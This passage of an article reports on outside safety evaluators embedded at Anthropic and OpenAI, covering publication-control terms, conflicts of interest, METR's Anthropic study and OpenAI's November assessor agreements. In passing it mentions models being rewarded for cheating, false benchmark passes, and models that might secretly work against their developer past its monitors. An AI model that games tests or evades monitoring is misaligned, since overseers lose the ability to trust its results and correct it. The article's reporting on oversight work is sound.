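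The companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

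Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and will pay for the work itself. Faculty is new to the role. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, while a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may still do good work, but an evaluator that works for a client on one project and criticises it on another has a conflict of interest that METR, which is funded by donations, largely avoids.

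Few organisations can afford to work as METR does. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who sees money as the main problem and asks who will pay evaluators. Anthropic has discussed pilot projects in which nonprofits would use their own funds. Anthropic would then not be paying them, but they would still have to cover the cost of computing, which most of them could not have afforded in the Hugging Face case.

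### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From mid-August to late October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study is the most extensive recent review of a developer's internal work, and it is separate from the September pledges. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress, and interviews with researchers. METR called the access to internal data unprecedented and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

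This access was deep, but it served a different purpose from reading transcripts. Sound benchmark scores can show how fast models are improving, but a reviewer who received only the scores would count any false passes as successes.

The public got less than METR did. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. By contrast, in its earlier *Frontier Risk Report*, METR could state that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from redactions noted in the text.

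Even so, the redactions did not prevent an unwelcome conclusion. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said publicly that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. Outsiders can weigh her judgment but can't check most of the evidence behind it.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the terms that OpenAI and the assessors have published.

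| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using saved versions of the model, transcripts from training and evaluation, and monitoring records | One training run only |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to and can withhold material |
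| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor training and correct bad behaviour | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's agreement gives the most direct access to how the model reached its result. Its staff can choose what to search for within the selected run and can test saved versions of the model themselves, which they couldn't do with the research model in the Hugging Face case. Training transcripts could also show whether OpenAI was rewarding the model for cheating. But OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. METR's October proposal calls for a broad survey of misbehaviour, including internal incidents, and for access to code and infrastructure close to that of an employee.

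Apollo's publication terms are unusually specific. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. It may publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

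That last rule gives readers a useful signal, because a series of refusals would look bad. It is also a reason to want the transcripts themselves, since Apollo could use them to establish a finding without OpenAI's confirmation. Apollo will receive training data, test results and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. Flagged behaviour is a poor basis for judging what the monitors missed, so Apollo will have to rely heavily on its own tests to judge that.

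The assessors do not have employee-level access. They cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of them is responsible for checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. thezvi still thinks the agreements are worthwhile and the assessors well chosen. It is reasonable to call the agreements a first step if the next ones are broader. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more access to OpenAI's tests and to how it uses the results in release decisions.

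OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord of 29 September rather than for Altman's pledge. The accord is much less demanding. According to NPR, the companies promised to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A company could apparently keep that promise by showing an auditor its policies and a summary of its tests. The accord is also voluntary, so an auditor who wanted the transcripts would still have to persuade the company to share them.

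Access to documents may also be of little use if staff are afraid to explain them. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR's team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who helped them understand how the company had assembled the transcripts and what was missing from them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties.
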